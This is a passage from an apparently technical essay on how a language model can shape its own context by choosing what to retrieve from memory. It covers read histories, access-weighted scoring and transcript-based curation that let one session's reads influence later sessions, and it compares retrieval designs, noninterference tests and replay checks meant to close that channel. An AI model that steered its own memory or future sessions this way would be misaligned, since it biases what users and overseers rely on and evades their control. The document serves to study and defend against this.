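The steering described so far stays within one session. A model might also choose what to read to affect a later session, but there is a strong argument that ordinary training gives it no reason to. In Search-R1, each run starts with a question from a fixed set, and the document collection never changes. The reward for a run depends only on that run's answer, so a query's advantage includes no credit for helping later runs. Each run does affect later ones by updating the model's parameters, but training doesn't reward steering that effect either.

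The argument assumes that sessions are independent and that training credits each one separately. It fails if a developer trains a model over several linked sessions, gives the reward at the end, and lets something the model reads outlast its session, and it can also fail in ways that are harder to notice.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* if the learning algorithm would find that behaviour given enough training. In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should defect every time, and the plain learners nearly always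 did.

Then they added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, but with large populations the agents often cooperated. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so the outer process copied them. Cooperation can also emerge without an outer process. In three of five runs of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous move, it tended to be cooperating again when the reward for its last cooperation arrived, and its estimates credited that reward to the current move.

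These learners were tiny, and some had a single parameter. No later test of this kind on language models appears to have been published, and the MONA experiments stay within one episode. But a developer may run a similar outer process by trying several versions of an assistant on customers for a month and keeping the one with the best ratings. If anything carries over between a customer's sessions, that choice also rewards a session's effects on later ones, which no single session's reward could pick up. If nothing carries over, it rewards only good individual sessions.

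As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's preparations benefited another. This reduced cooperation to near the plain learners' level in most of their simple tests. It didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made the system shift its users' interests faster and further. For memory, the equivalent would be to move each version of the assistant to a different customer's store after every session.

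## How reads in one session can affect later sessions

Moving assistants between customers' stores matters only if something carries over from one session to the next. This can happen even when a store rejects every write, because the ban protects only the text of the notes. The software that runs the store may also record which notes it returned and when, and use that record to rank notes, delete them or rewrite the whole store. The store's behaviour can then change during a session even though its contents stay fixed.

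In the loop described earlier, what a search returned, R(q, M), depended only on the query and the store. If the software keeps a history of reads, H, the loop becomes:

```
rₜ   = R(qₜ, M, Hₜ)
Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + (qₜ, rₜ)
```

H doesn't reset when a session ends. The same query can therefore return a different pair of notes on Tuesday than it did on Monday, even if the notes haven't changed, because of what the model looked up in between. This influence is weaker than leaving a note, since a later session sees only the notes that come back and not H itself. Still, a ban on writing doesn't by itself keep sessions separate.

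### Scoring by last access

A widely copied formula comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which describes a simulated village whose inhabitants run on ChatGPT. Each inhabitant's experiences go into a list of short texts, and each text has a creation time and a last-access time. To pick texts for the model's context, the software adds up three scores. Relevance is the similarity between the text's embedding and that of the current situation. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives each new text. Recency depends on h, the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the text:

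recency = 0.995ʰ

A text last read a day ago scores 0.995²⁴ = 0.89, and one unread for 30 days scores 0.995⁷²⁰ = 0.03. Before adding the different kinds of score together, the software rescales each kind so that the lowest text gets 0 and the highest gets 1, which can magnify small differences. For example, if every text in a store was last read either one or two days ago, the raw scores of 0.89 and 0.79 become 1 and 0.

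Suppose the original store of three Harlow notes uses this formula and returns two notes per search. The model rated all three equally important, so importance doesn't affect the order. Today's query, "Harlow's record as a supplier", has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). By similarity alone, the search would return the notes on the replaced parts (0.96) and the late delivery (0.80) but not the one on the low price (0.60). But another session searched the same store once yesterday. The two notes that search returned now have a rescaled recency of 1, and the third, unread for 30 days, has 0.

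| Stored note | Rescaled relevance to today's query | Total if yesterday's search was for complaints | Total if yesterday's search was for reasons to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow delivered late in March | 0.56 | 1.56 | 0.56 |
| Harlow replaced the faulty parts free of charge | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Harlow charges less than its three rivals | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Today's session reads the late-delivery note in one case and the low-price note in the other. In the second case, the search also refreshes the low-price note's access time, so the late-delivery note still ranks lower the next time someone runs the same query. Even a search for complaints would only tie the two notes, at 1.00 each.

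Correct reasoning protects less against selective searching when the search happened in another session, because a careful reader can allow for its own query but not for one it knows nothing about.

The village's models write some of the queries themselves. Two or three times a day, the software prompts the model to write questions about recent events, such as what topic an inhabitant is passionate about, and retrieves texts for each question. Those retrievals presumably reset the access times too.

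*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), which compares agent-memory systems, reports that most memories that rely on retrieval still use this scheme. It describes recency only as an exponential decay, though, and a system that counts hours from a note's creation has no dependence on reads. Several newer systems clearly do count reads:

- AutoMem's *Consolidation & Decay* multiplies each note's score by an access factor. The factor is 1 if the agent read the note in the last 24 hours, and otherwise e to the power of −0.05 times the days since the last read. After 30 days it is 0.22.
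- Mem0's *Memory Decay for Long-Running Agents* describes a setting that reinforces notes when the system retrieves them. Developers switch it on for each project.
- *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) gives each note a strength S that grows with the logarithm of its access count, and a retention of e to the power of −t/S after time t. Notes pass from active to archived and count as forgotten once retention falls to 0.05.

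If the other terms in the last formula are zero, a note the agent has read nine times takes 3.3 times as long to reach the forgotten stage as a note it has read once.

Some systems delete notes that go unread. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, calls this frequency-based forgetting and gives the example of MemOS, which removes items that have gone unused for a long time. Deletion makes selection permanent, as forgetting does in Bénabou and Tirole's model of human memory. The contents of such a store can therefore change even if the model has no permission to write to it.

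### Ranking that learns from use

Access times show only that the software returned a note. Other systems try to learn which notes were useful. Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, store an importance value w for each note, which starts from use and not from a rating at the time of writing. After each answer, the software calculates τ, the share of the note's distinct words that also appear in the answer, and updates the value:

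w ← min(1, w + 0.30 × τ / (rank + 1))

Rank is the note's place in the search results. The value never falls, and in later searches it multiplies the note's similarity score by roughly 1 + w.

The model affects this value through the queries it writes and how it words its answers. An answer that repeats a note word for word has τ = 1, so quoting a note raises that note in future rankings. The update does not depend on whether the answer was correct. In the recommended version, the update applies only when the model gave its own answer a high enough probability, but Anand and colleagues acknowledge that a confidently wrong model can still reinforce irrelevant notes.

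They also point out that notes the system has already retrieved get more chances to earn credit. To counter this, they add a bonus for notes that rarely come back:

bonus = 0.05 × √(log(1 + t) / (1 + n))

t is the number of queries so far and n is how often the system has retrieved the note. Suppose a note about Harlow's prices has come first in five searches, and each answer used 60% of its words. Its importance is 5 × 0.30 × 0.6 / 2 = 0.45. For a new query, the price note has a similarity of 0.8, and a never-retrieved note about lapsed insurance has a similarity of 1.0, the highest possible. Leaving aside the formula's other terms, the price note scores 0.8 × 1.45 = 1.16 and the insurance note scores 1.00. After 100 queries, the bonus is 0.04 for the price note and 0.11 for the insurance note, so the price note still scores about 0.1 higher. The bonus grows too slowly with t to close a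 gap like this soon.

Anand and colleagues tested the system on 1,905 questions about ten long conversations and measured how much of the relevant evidence appeared in the top five results. Learning from use without the bonus raised this recall by 0.42 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. With the bonus, the gain was 1.13 points. This pattern is consistent with often-retrieved notes crowding out useful ones, but Anand and colleagues did not test the difference between the two gains. In another benchmark, every question came with a fresh store, so nothing learned from one question could carry over to the next.

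Feng, Ding and Fan (2026), in *The Retriever Should Remember*, provide the clearest case of frozen contents without frozen behaviour. They built the complete memory store for each conversation before asking any questions and then kept it fixed. What grew was a table of scores, with a row for each note and a column for each past question. For a new question, embedding search picks 200 candidate notes, and a small language model judges how relevant some of them are to the question. It judges all 200 for each of the first ten questions but only 35 from the forty-first onwards. The software estimates the missing scores from the table:

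estimated score = μ + αᵢ + βₜ + pᵢ · zₜ

The terms are an overall average μ, an adjustment αᵢ for note i, an adjustment βₜ for question t, and a product that captures which kinds of note suit which kinds of question. A note that scored well on past questions gets a larger αᵢ, so it starts with a higher score on every later question.

Feng and colleagues found that the notes chosen through estimated scores raised answer accuracy by 0.78% to 2.79% beyond what the directly scored notes achieved alone, so a developer might want to keep the history. Their questions came from a benchmark, in a fixed order. If an agent wrote the queries instead, its choices would fill the table, and a later session would get rankings that partly reflect what the agent had asked before. The method limits this by using half of its direct judgements, after the first ten questions, on randomly chosen notes outside the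 most similar ones.

Neither experiment measured how strongly reads build on themselves. *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Song and Cai, 2026) comes closer, counting how often agents accessed each memory while moving around artificial networks of linked states under different retrieval methods. On one type of network, the Gini coefficient of access was 0.350 with no retrieval and 0.633 with retrieval that favours frequently used items. The most-accessed memory was accessed 5 times as often as the median memory in the first case and 38 times as often in the second.

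Most of that inequality, though, comes from returning a few items at a time. Retrieval without a preference for often-used items kept 92–94% of it on the same type of network. The agents in these experiments also added to their memory as they moved, and no one appears to have measured this inequality for a store that the agent only reads.

### Curation from transcripts

An agent that opens files by path, as in Claude Managed Agents, gets the same text however often it has opened them. But the next session may receive a different store. Anthropic's *Dreams* documents dreaming, a feature still in research preview, in which a Claude model reads a memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store. The model merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new insights from the transcripts. The original store is unchanged, and the developer can review the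 new one, then attach it to later sessions or discard it. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can also let dreaming update memory automatically.

The agent's reads appear in the session's event stream, so a dream could use them. The launch announcement includes "workflows that agents converge on" among the patterns that dreaming finds. If twenty sessions all searched Harlow's on-time deliveries first, a dream might record that as the normal way to assess a supplier. It might also keep the files that agents often opened and merge the rest. These effects are inferences, since Anthropic does not state that reading a file affects whether a dream keeps it, and no published experiment appears to test this.

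Transcripts also contain what the model wrote, so a session with no write access can still add new sentences to a later store if a dream includes that session and uses something the model concluded in it. This gives the model some ability to write to memory, beyond choosing what to read, but only to the extent that the dreaming model keeps the material and the developer approves it.

In other products the influence of reads on curation is part of the documented design. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes a nightly job in an open-source personal agent. The job moves entries from the agent's short-term notes into `MEMORY.md`, its long-term memory file. Every short-term candidate gets a weighted score, and three of its six main signals draw on past retrieval:

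| Signal | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.30 | How well the entry matched when the agent retrieved it |
| Frequency | 0.24 | How many short-term signals the entry has accumulated |
| Query diversity | 0.15 | How many different queries surfaced it |

A candidate must also pass minimum levels for its score, its recall count and its number of distinct queries. When a user runs the promotion by hand, OpenClaw by default requires at least three recalls and two distinct queries. A note that an agent looks up three times, using two different wordings, meets both requirements, but it still needs a high enough score. An earlier version of the feature relied even more on past recall, since all four signals OpenClaw listed for it measured recall.

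OpenClaw also guards against one kind of loop. Before the job reads session transcripts, OpenClaw removes text that the agent recalled from memory, so that the agent can't learn its own memories again as if they were new, but this doesn't change the recall counts.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses citations instead. According to Vaughan's blog post *Memory Lifecycle Management* (2026), the software raises a memory's usage count each time the agent cites it. The next consolidation, a background job that rewrites the memory files, ranks memories first by that count and then by the date of last use. At the start of each session, the software adds a memory summary of up to 5,000 tokens to the model's instructions. A citation in one session can therefore help determine what a later session reads without any query. The software also prunes source material that has gone unused for too long, according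 to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Memory Internals* (2026). The count measures citation, which can differ from reliance, as Khan and Bhuyan's experiments showed.

In *MEMOIR*, a separate job merges overlapping notes after asking a language model, with three different prompts, whether the merged text loses anything. Two favourable verdicts are usually enough, but all three are needed if any note in the group has high importance. Notes used in earlier answers have higher importance, so they are harder to merge away.

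Curation can make a store worse even without steering. When Anand and colleagues merged notes without those checks, an audit found lost facts in 18 of 100 merges, compared with none in 100 when the checks applied. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) also disputes the assumption that a round of consolidation can do no harm, and recommends keeping records of individual episodes separate from the generalisations a model draws from them.

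### When a store is read-only in effect

A store is effectively read-only if nothing a model does in one session changes what the store returns in another. For this to hold, the contents must stay fixed, scoring must not depend on past reads, and curation must not draw on the model's sessions. A read-only mount prevents only the session that has it from changing the contents, so other sessions may still be able to change them.

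A developer can check whether any files have changed by saving a list of every file's path and fingerprint before one session and comparing it with a new list before the next. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that changes if the text changes. Anthropic supplies one for each memory and records every change, although it may delete older records after 30 days. The developer should also save the store's identifier. A dream creates a new store and leaves the old one intact, so the old store's fingerprints would still match even if someone had attached the new store in its place.

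Checking for access-dependent scoring starts with the settings and source code, where a last-access time, a read count or a learned weight would be the sign. A behavioural test is more reliable:

1. Make two identical copies of the store.
2. On one copy, run many searches that bring back the same few notes. Leave the other copy alone.
3. Run the same test queries, in the same order, on both copies and compare the results.

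The untouched copy is necessary because many systems also score notes by age, so results change over time even when nothing is read. Some search software gives slightly different results from run to run, so the comparison needs several pairs of copies. If the results depend on reads and the developer can't turn that off, clearing the read history before every session has the same effect as turning it off. If an agent only opens files by path, no notes are scored, so this condition holds automatically.

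To curate the store, a developer needs to know who and what can write to it, including people who edit it after reading the agent's reports. Each dream lists the sessions it used, so a developer can exclude those in which an agent read the store. OpenAI's *Memories* explains that a Codex user can let a conversation use existing memories without letting Codex generate new ones from it. The page does not mention usage counts, so finding out whether citations in such a conversation still raise them would take a separate test. OpenClaw's nightly job runs unless the user turns it off. None of these settings stops a user from carrying an answer from one session into the next.

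A developer who wants to keep dreams could measure whether reads influence them by running one dream on a store and a set of transcripts, then another on the same store with transcripts that differ only in which files the agent opened. Each version would need several runs, because a model can write different stores from identical inputs.

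## Which retrieval designs close the channel, and what they leave open

Clearing the read history stops one session's searches from affecting the next. Within a session, the model still affects what it reads whenever its queries determine what the software loads. A developer can have something else choose what to load, such as a fixed rule, the user or another program. Whether this closes the selection channel depends on the replacement's inputs. The channel is closed if the software would have loaded the same text from memory whatever the model had output.

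Computer security has an exact version of this test. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, call one group of users noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. They take the sequence w of all the commands that users have given, delete the first group's commands, and require that the second group would see the same thing either way, for every possible w. For memory, w is the sequence of user messages and model outputs so far, and L(w) is the text that the software loads from the store. The channel is closed if

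```
L(w) = L(w with the model's outputs deleted),   for every possible w
```

According to SRI, where Goguen and Meseguer worked, noninterference later provided a formal basis for military security policies. Here, noninterference covers only text from the memory store, and the model's own reasoning and replies stay in the context under every design.

### Loading everything, or the same part every time

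The simplest way to pass the test is to load the whole store. Google Cloud's *Fetch memories* describes a request that returns every memory in a given scope, such as everything stored about one user, if the developer supplies no search parameters. The model writes no query, so nothing it outputs can affect the result. An assistant that loads all ten of Harlow's delivery records reads the five late ones along with the five on-time ones.

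The test also has to hold after the notes are loaded. When a context fills up, some software drops the oldest text or has the model summarise it. The model's outputs then help to determine how long the notes stay in the context and whether they keep their original wording. A developer who wants the channel closed for a long session has to reload the notes or protect them from being cut.

Large memory stores don't fit in a context, so a developer may load the same selection of memories in every session. Google Cloud lets developers filter memories by topic, date or wording. One of its sample filters selects memories that mention allergies and have changed since the start of 2026. A filter like this takes no input from the model, so it passes the test.

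The selection can still be one-sided when the channel is closed. If the developer's filter happens to load only the five on-time records, an assistant that treats them as a random sample reaches the same 97% confidence in Harlow as one that searched for them itself, and it can't look up the rest. Developers also tend to adjust their filters after reading what the assistant did in earlier sessions, so the model's past outputs can affect the selection indirectly.

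### Searching with the user's message

A common compromise is to load the notes that best match the user's latest message. Google Cloud suggests using the last user turn as the query, and its search returns three memories by default.

Google's preloading tool, which fetched the driver's preferred temperature in the car example, appears to work this way too. According to Google's *Class PreloadMemoryTool*, which documents the TypeScript version, the tool runs automatically for each request to the model, and the model never calls it. The page doesn't specify the search text. According to an automated summary of the code in *Add support of the preload memory tool* (2026), the Go version, contributed by the user git-hulk, extracts the user's query, searches with it and adds the results to the system instructions. The independent Rust version, adk-rs, runs only when there is user content to search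 with. These sources suggest that the tool searches with the user's message, but a developer who depends on this should log the actual search text. Goguen and Meseguer similarly argue that proving a system's design secure isn't enough, because someone also has to check that the code follows the design.

The search text matters because the tool runs on every request to the model, and a model that calls three tools in a row takes four requests to produce a reply. If every search uses the user's message, all four return the same notes, unless the ranking depends on past reads. If the tool instead searched with the most recent text in the context, then after the first tool call it would be searching with results the model had asked for.

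#### How the model's reply reaches the next query

On the first turn of a session, the model hasn't written anything, so searching with the user's message passes the test. From the second turn onwards, the user is usually responding to something the model wrote. Suppose the user asks whether to renew with Harlow, and the software loads the notes on the low price and the late delivery. The model could accurately mention either the price or the delivery first.

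| The assistant's reply | The user's next message | Notes that the software loads next |
|---|---|---|
| Harlow is cheaper than its rivals. Are you thinking of a longer contract? | Yes, would they give a discount for that? | Harlow discounts two-year contracts. Harlow charges less than its three rivals. |
| Harlow delivered late in March. Was that a problem for you? | Yes, why were they late? | A strike closed the port for two weeks in March. Brandt's orders also came late that month. |

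The assistant never issued a query and the user typed both messages freely, but the assistant's reply on turn one still determined what it read on turn two.

The sample dialogue in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank quickstart with Agent Development Kit* has the same structure. The car assistant asks "What temperature do you prefer?", the driver answers that 71 degrees is comfortable, and the toolkit searches memory again. If the assistant had asked about the seat instead, the driver's next message and the search would have been about the seat.

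Whether this counts as interference depends on whether the developer treats the user as part of the system. If the system is only the software, the user's messages are outside inputs. Deleting the model's outputs leaves those messages unchanged, so the software loads the same notes and the design passes on every turn. If the system includes the user, deleting the model's replies would also change what the user wrote next, so the design fails from the second turn. Goguen and Meseguer's framework allows either choice. They note that users presumably get information in ways their model doesn't describe, but they also say that their approach applies to systems with manual parts. An analysis of how a model shapes its own context has to include the user, because the model's replies change what the user writes next and therefore what the model reads.

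This influence builds up over a conversation. Suppose each reply raises a topic, and the user's next message takes it up one time in five, independently of the other turns. The user has read nine replies by the tenth message, so the chance that at least one search has followed a topic the model raised is 1 − 0.8⁹ = 87%. The influence is still much weaker than choosing queries directly. If the model can raise any of 16 topics, each reply passes at most 0.2 × log₂ 16 = 0.8 bits to the next search, compared with 13.3 bits for opening one file out of 10,000. The one-in-five figure is invented. The real share would vary a lot, and is probably high when the assistant ends each reply by suggesting what to ask next.

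A developer can close this route by searching only with the session's first message and keeping the retrieved notes throughout. But a user who first asks about prices and then asks about Harlow's insurance on turn ten gets an answer based on notes about prices. A user may also arrive with a question that an earlier session prompted, and no rule within the session can prevent that.

### Letting someone else pick

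#### A person

Under the Model Context Protocol, an application may let the user browse stored items in a list, search and filter them, or accept suggestions based on the conversation so far. In the protocol's travel-planning example, the user selects the items before the model has output anything, so the channel is closed for those items. It reopens if the user picks items after reading the model's replies, or if the application bases its suggestions on those replies.

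A user who picks items mid-conversation may give the model more control than one who only types messages, because the model can ask for an item by name. If it writes "it would help to see the March delivery report" and the user attaches the report, the model has retrieved a specific note without a search tool, though it would have to know or guess that the report exists.

#### A separate model

In some designs, a second model, the retriever, does the searching. If the retriever reads the whole conversation, its input includes the main model's outputs, so the channel is open. The channel is also open if the retriever searches with the main model's draft answer, since the draft then works as a query. If the retriever reads only the user's messages, the channel is as closed as when the system searches with those messages directly, and the main model can still influence retrieval through the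 user.

A retriever that shares the main model's training may write much the same queries as the main model would. Suppose GPT-5.6 Luna answers questions and a second copy of Luna, which sees only the user's messages, writes the queries. In Xiao and Yu's experiments, most of Luna's queries contained the wrong name that the user had suggested. The second copy would read the same suggestion, so it would probably write similar queries. The design would pass the test because the first copy's outputs wouldn't affect the search, but the first copy would still read much the same one-sided documents.

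Noninterference only concerns cause and effect within a session, so two models with the same tendencies can still make the same choices. However, closing the channel would keep the first copy's mistaken guess from turning into a query that brings back notes reinforcing it, because the second copy can't react to the first copy's reasoning. To avoid shared tendencies, a developer needs a retriever with different training or a simple rule such as keyword matching on the user's words.

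If the developer rewards the retriever according to the final answer, the retriever has a control incentive on what the main model reads, like a model that runs its own searches. Training it instead on judgements of each note's relevance to the question avoids this, because those judgements don't depend on the final answer.

A developer can also narrow the channel without closing it by restricting what the main model can pass to the retriever. If the model only decides whether to search, and the software searches with the user's message, each decision carries at most 1 bit. If the model picks one of eight topics and the software handles the rest of the search, each choice carries at most 3 bits.

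#### Where the influence goes

If the model doesn't choose what to retrieve, someone or something else does, and that party is in the position of the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, with the model as the judge. A user who already wants to keep Harlow may attach only the notes in its favour. A marketplace that runs its own retriever could favour notes about the suppliers that pay it. The model is then in the same position as the sub-agent that received five on-time records under a neutral heading, and it may have no way to look for other notes.

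It can still be better for a user or a developer's fixed rule to choose the notes instead of the model. Users are often entitled to decide what their assistant reads about them, and a developer can publish the rule for others to inspect. But a person who picks the notes can be as biased as a model, and so can a retriever. Only loading the whole store prevents anyone from selecting notes at retrieval, though whoever wrote or deleted notes has still influenced what the model reads.

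### Committing to queries before seeing results

In another design, the model still writes the queries but must write them all before it sees any results. The software then runs them together and loads whatever they return. This design fails the noninterference test, because different queries would still load different notes, but it does stop one result from prompting the next query. In the port-strike example, the assistant might have written "complaints about Harlow" and "suppliers other than Harlow" in advance, but it couldn't have written a search about the port, which it learned about only from a note.

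Statistics offers a well-studied precedent. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) note in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that standard statistical theory assumes researchers fix their questions before they see the data. In practice, they look at the data, think of new questions and test them on the same data. One proposed remedy is preregistration, which means writing down the whole plan for collecting and analysing the data in advance.

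To see how much harm a single look can do, suppose an analyst has records of 100 past orders. Each record includes 101 yes-or-no details set by coin flips, so they are unrelated to whether the order came late.

1. For each detail, the analyst asks how often it matched lateness in the 100 records. The answers scatter around 50%, typically within about five points.
2. She builds a prediction rule from the answers. Each detail votes for "late" or "on time" in whichever direction it happened to lean, and the majority wins.
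3. She asks how often the rule is right. On the 100 recorded orders, the answer will be about 79%. On new orders, it will be 50%.

She asked 102 questions, and only the last depended on earlier answers. Every answer was accurate about the records, but the last one was badly wrong about Harlow's future orders. Dwork and colleagues point out more generally that even one round of adaptivity, in which the analyst chooses questions based on earlier answers, can mislead.

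If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, each extra question requires few extra records. By a standard bound, the analyst needs 185 orders to be 95% sure that one answer is within 10 points of the truth, and 416 to be 95% sure of all 102 at once. Collecting fresh orders for every question would take more than 18,000. When the questions may depend on earlier answers and the analyst uses plain averages, the number of records needed can grow in proportion to the number of questions, m, rather than to log m. Dwork and colleagues give methods that need fewer records. One adds random noise to each answer and needs a number of records that grows roughly with the square root of m. Another needs a number proportional to r log m, where r is the number of rounds of adaptivity, so the requirement grows much faster with rounds than with questions.

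These formulas don't carry over to an assistant reading its memory, because the notes aren't a random sample and the assistant isn't estimating averages. Adding noise doesn't carry over well either, because an average is still useful with some noise in it, but a garbled note isn't. The point about rounds does seem to apply. If a model writes ten queries together, none of them can react to another's results, but if it writes them one at a time, each of the last nine can react to earlier results. A developer who wants to limit how much a model's earlier results shape its later queries should therefore limit the number of rounds, not just the number of searches. A ten-turn conversation with a new batch of queries on each turn has ten rounds.

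Requiring the assistant to commit to its queries in advance doesn't restrict which queries it chooses. It can commit to searching only for "Harlow orders that arrived on time." The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example also commits to his investigation in advance, and he still doubles the rate of convictions. Commitment does little for a careful reader that has the whole context, because on average any search leaves that reader's belief unchanged, whether or not earlier results prompted the search.

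People and programs that see the queries from outside gain more. A sub-agent that receives the notes and the list of committed queries can rule out that the main agent chose the queries in reaction to the notes. An overseer can review the list before any results exist, which fits the rule in Farquhar and colleagues' method that approval of a step must not depend on its outcome.

### Adding notes the model did not ask for

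Another option is to let the model search freely and have the software add notes the model didn't request. Google Cloud's sample agent does this with both the preloading tool and the search tool. The example agent in git-hulk's contribution does too, and its instructions tell the model to use the preloaded memories first and search if it needs more. The preloaded notes depend only on the user's message, so the model can't exclude them, but the notes it finds by searching still depend on its queries.

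The software could instead choose additions that counteract the model's selection. Suppose a naive assistant has searched for on-time deliveries in the store of ten records, and the software then adds some of the late ones that the search left out. Each one halves the odds:

| Late records added | Odds that Harlow is reliable | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32:1 | 97% |
| 1 | 16:1 | 94% |
| 3 | 4:1 | 80% |
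| 5 | 1:1 | 50% |

Adding only a few unrequested records therefore does little for a reader that ignores how the notes were selected. Restoring the balance takes as many unrequested records as requested ones. These additions also fail the noninterference test, because which records the search left out depends on what the search was for. But they do reduce the bias, so a design can fail the test and still be an improvement.

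A simpler addition is a line such as "5 of 10 delivery records shown". A reader that corrects for its own selection needs this count to calculate the correction, but the count won't help a reader that doesn't.

The added notes also have to reach the model. If the software only lists them among the search results, the model may not open them, just as search agents left many documents unopened in the experiments. It is safer to put the notes' full text in the context.

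### The designs compared

| Design | Who selects | On what input | Does the model's output affect what is loaded? | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole store | Nobody | None | No | Notes may drop out of a long context, or survive only in the model's summary |
| Same notes in every session | Developer | The store, and perhaps past transcripts | Not within the session | The developer's selection may be one-sided |
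| Search with the first message only | Software | The first message | Not within the session | Later questions get notes chosen for the first one |
| Search with the latest message | Software | The latest message | Yes, from the second turn, through the user | Influence grows with the length of the conversation |
| Person picks | User | Whatever the user has read | Only if the user or the list of suggestions draws on the model's replies | The user's own aims |
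| Separate retriever that sees only the user's messages | Retriever | The user's messages | Yes, from the second turn, through the user | Tendencies that it shares with the main model, and its own training |
| Separate retriever that sees the conversation or drafts | Retriever | The model's outputs as well | Yes | Nearly everything that model-chosen retrieval leaves open |
| Committed queries | Model | The context before any results | Yes, but results can't prompt new queries within a batch | One-sided initial queries |
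| Model's queries plus added notes | Model and software | The model's context, and the rule for additions | Yes, except for additions that don't depend on its output | The model may ignore the additions |

### Why reliance survives every design

These designs control which notes reach the context, but not what the model does with them once they are there. An assistant with all ten delivery records in its context may write in its reasoning that Harlow delivered on time in January, February, May, June and August. The sentence is true, and every later step is conditioned on it. By writing it, the assistant has singled out the same records that a search for on-time deliveries would have returned.

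The full records are still there, so later steps can notice the other five. How often they do varies by model, and Xiao and Yu's experiments found a gap between MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 5.

No rule about loading notes can remove this kind of influence, because a model that uses its memory has to give some notes more weight than others. A developer could replace the model's judgement with a program that counts late deliveries and applies a threshold. That would work for a narrow question such as whether Harlow is punctual, but assistants are mostly given memory to help with judgements that nobody has reduced to a count.

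### Testing a design by replaying sessions

A developer can estimate how much the model's choice of queries matters by replaying a recorded session with queries from another source. For the purchasing assistant, the check could run as follows:

1. Save the user's messages, a copy of the store and any read history, along with every query the assistant wrote and what it returned.
2. Get a new set of queries for the same question from another source, such as a person, a rule that searches with the user's message, or a model from a different developer.
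3. Run these queries on the copy of the store. Put them and their results in the context in place of the assistant's own.
4. Have the assistant answer from that context, and repeat the whole procedure many times.
5. Compare the notes and the answers with those from sessions in which the assistant wrote its own queries.

The last step needs two groups of sessions with the assistant's own queries, because runs differ even when nothing has changed. Pagadala and colleagues used a similar baseline when they compared the pages their agents retrieved. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recommendations to renew from 50% to 70% at the usual significance threshold, a developer needs about 93 runs in each group.

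If the notes differ but the answers don't, the choice of queries didn't matter much for that question, as with the folder of near-identical delivery receipts. If both differ, the queries changed the answer, but the comparison doesn't show which queries were better. If the store is small enough to load in full, a third group of runs with every note in the context gives a reference that doesn't depend on the choice of queries.

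If the notes are the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the question may leave little room for choice or the two sources may share tendencies, which is likely if both are models from the same family. Running the check with several unrelated sources helps separate these explanations.

Replaying recorded messages also misses the assistant's influence on what the user says next. The recorded user asks about a discount on turn two whatever the assistant replied on turn one, so a design that searches with the user's latest message would appear to close the channel. To measure this influence, the developer needs people, or a model playing the user, to respond to each changed reply.

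A replay can show that the channel is open but not that it is closed, because Goguen and Meseguer's definition covers every possible sequence of inputs and a replay tries only some of them. To show that it is closed, someone has to trace the loading code's inputs and confirm that nothing the model outputs can reach them, even through the user.

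## What fixed retrieval costs in accuracy and money

A developer who stops the model from writing queries loses whatever those queries would have found, and how much that matters depends on the question. Fixed retrieval can cost less or more than letting the model search. Running one search with the user's message is about the cheapest way to use a memory store, while loading the whole store can cost far more than model-written searches.

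### Questions that need two steps

Suppose a user asks the purchasing assistant, "Which office does the person who approved the Harlow contract work in?" One stored note records that Priya Nair approved the contract. Another lists her office as Leeds and is one of 200 notes that each give one employee's office.

A search with the user's message returns five notes. The approval note comes first because it mentions Harlow and the contract. The 200 office notes all match the question about equally well, so the Leeds note has a 4 in 200, or 2%, chance of taking one of the other four places. A model that writes its own queries reads the approval note, searches for "Priya Nair office" and finds the answer. Nobody could have written that query without knowing who approved the contract.

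A fixed rule can sometimes make the second step too. It could search again with the text of the top result, which contains Priya Nair's name. The second search would then depend only on the user's question and the store, so the selection channel would stay closed. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey by Tang, Li and colleagues, describes a method, Q-RAG, that similarly searches over several rounds without generating text between them.

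The rule fails when no note states the link between the steps. To answer "Who approved the contract with our least punctual supplier?", someone must count late deliveries before the second search can start. According to Mishra and colleagues, a single pass of retrieval cannot handle later searches that depend on intermediate deductions. A separate retriever that never sees the main model's outputs could do the counting, but its searches would cost about as much as an agent's.

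### A fixed pipeline against an agent

*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed retrieval pipeline with an agent. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from retrieved text. The fixed pipeline uses a router to decide whether a question needs a search, a language model to rewrite the question, and a small model, called a reranker, to reorder the top 20 search results by relevance. The agent has one search tool and decides whether to search, what to search for and whether to search again.

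They used four collections: financial advice (FiQA), general questions (NQ), factual claims to verify (FEVER) and a forum on English grammar (CQADupStack). The table shows NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Collection | User's own words | Pipeline rewrites the query | Agent rewrites the query |
|---|---|---|---|
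| Financial advice | 45.3 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| General questions | 43.7 | 43.9 | 51.7 |
| Claims to verify | 66.2 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
| Grammar forum | 45.8 | 42.8 | 44.3 |

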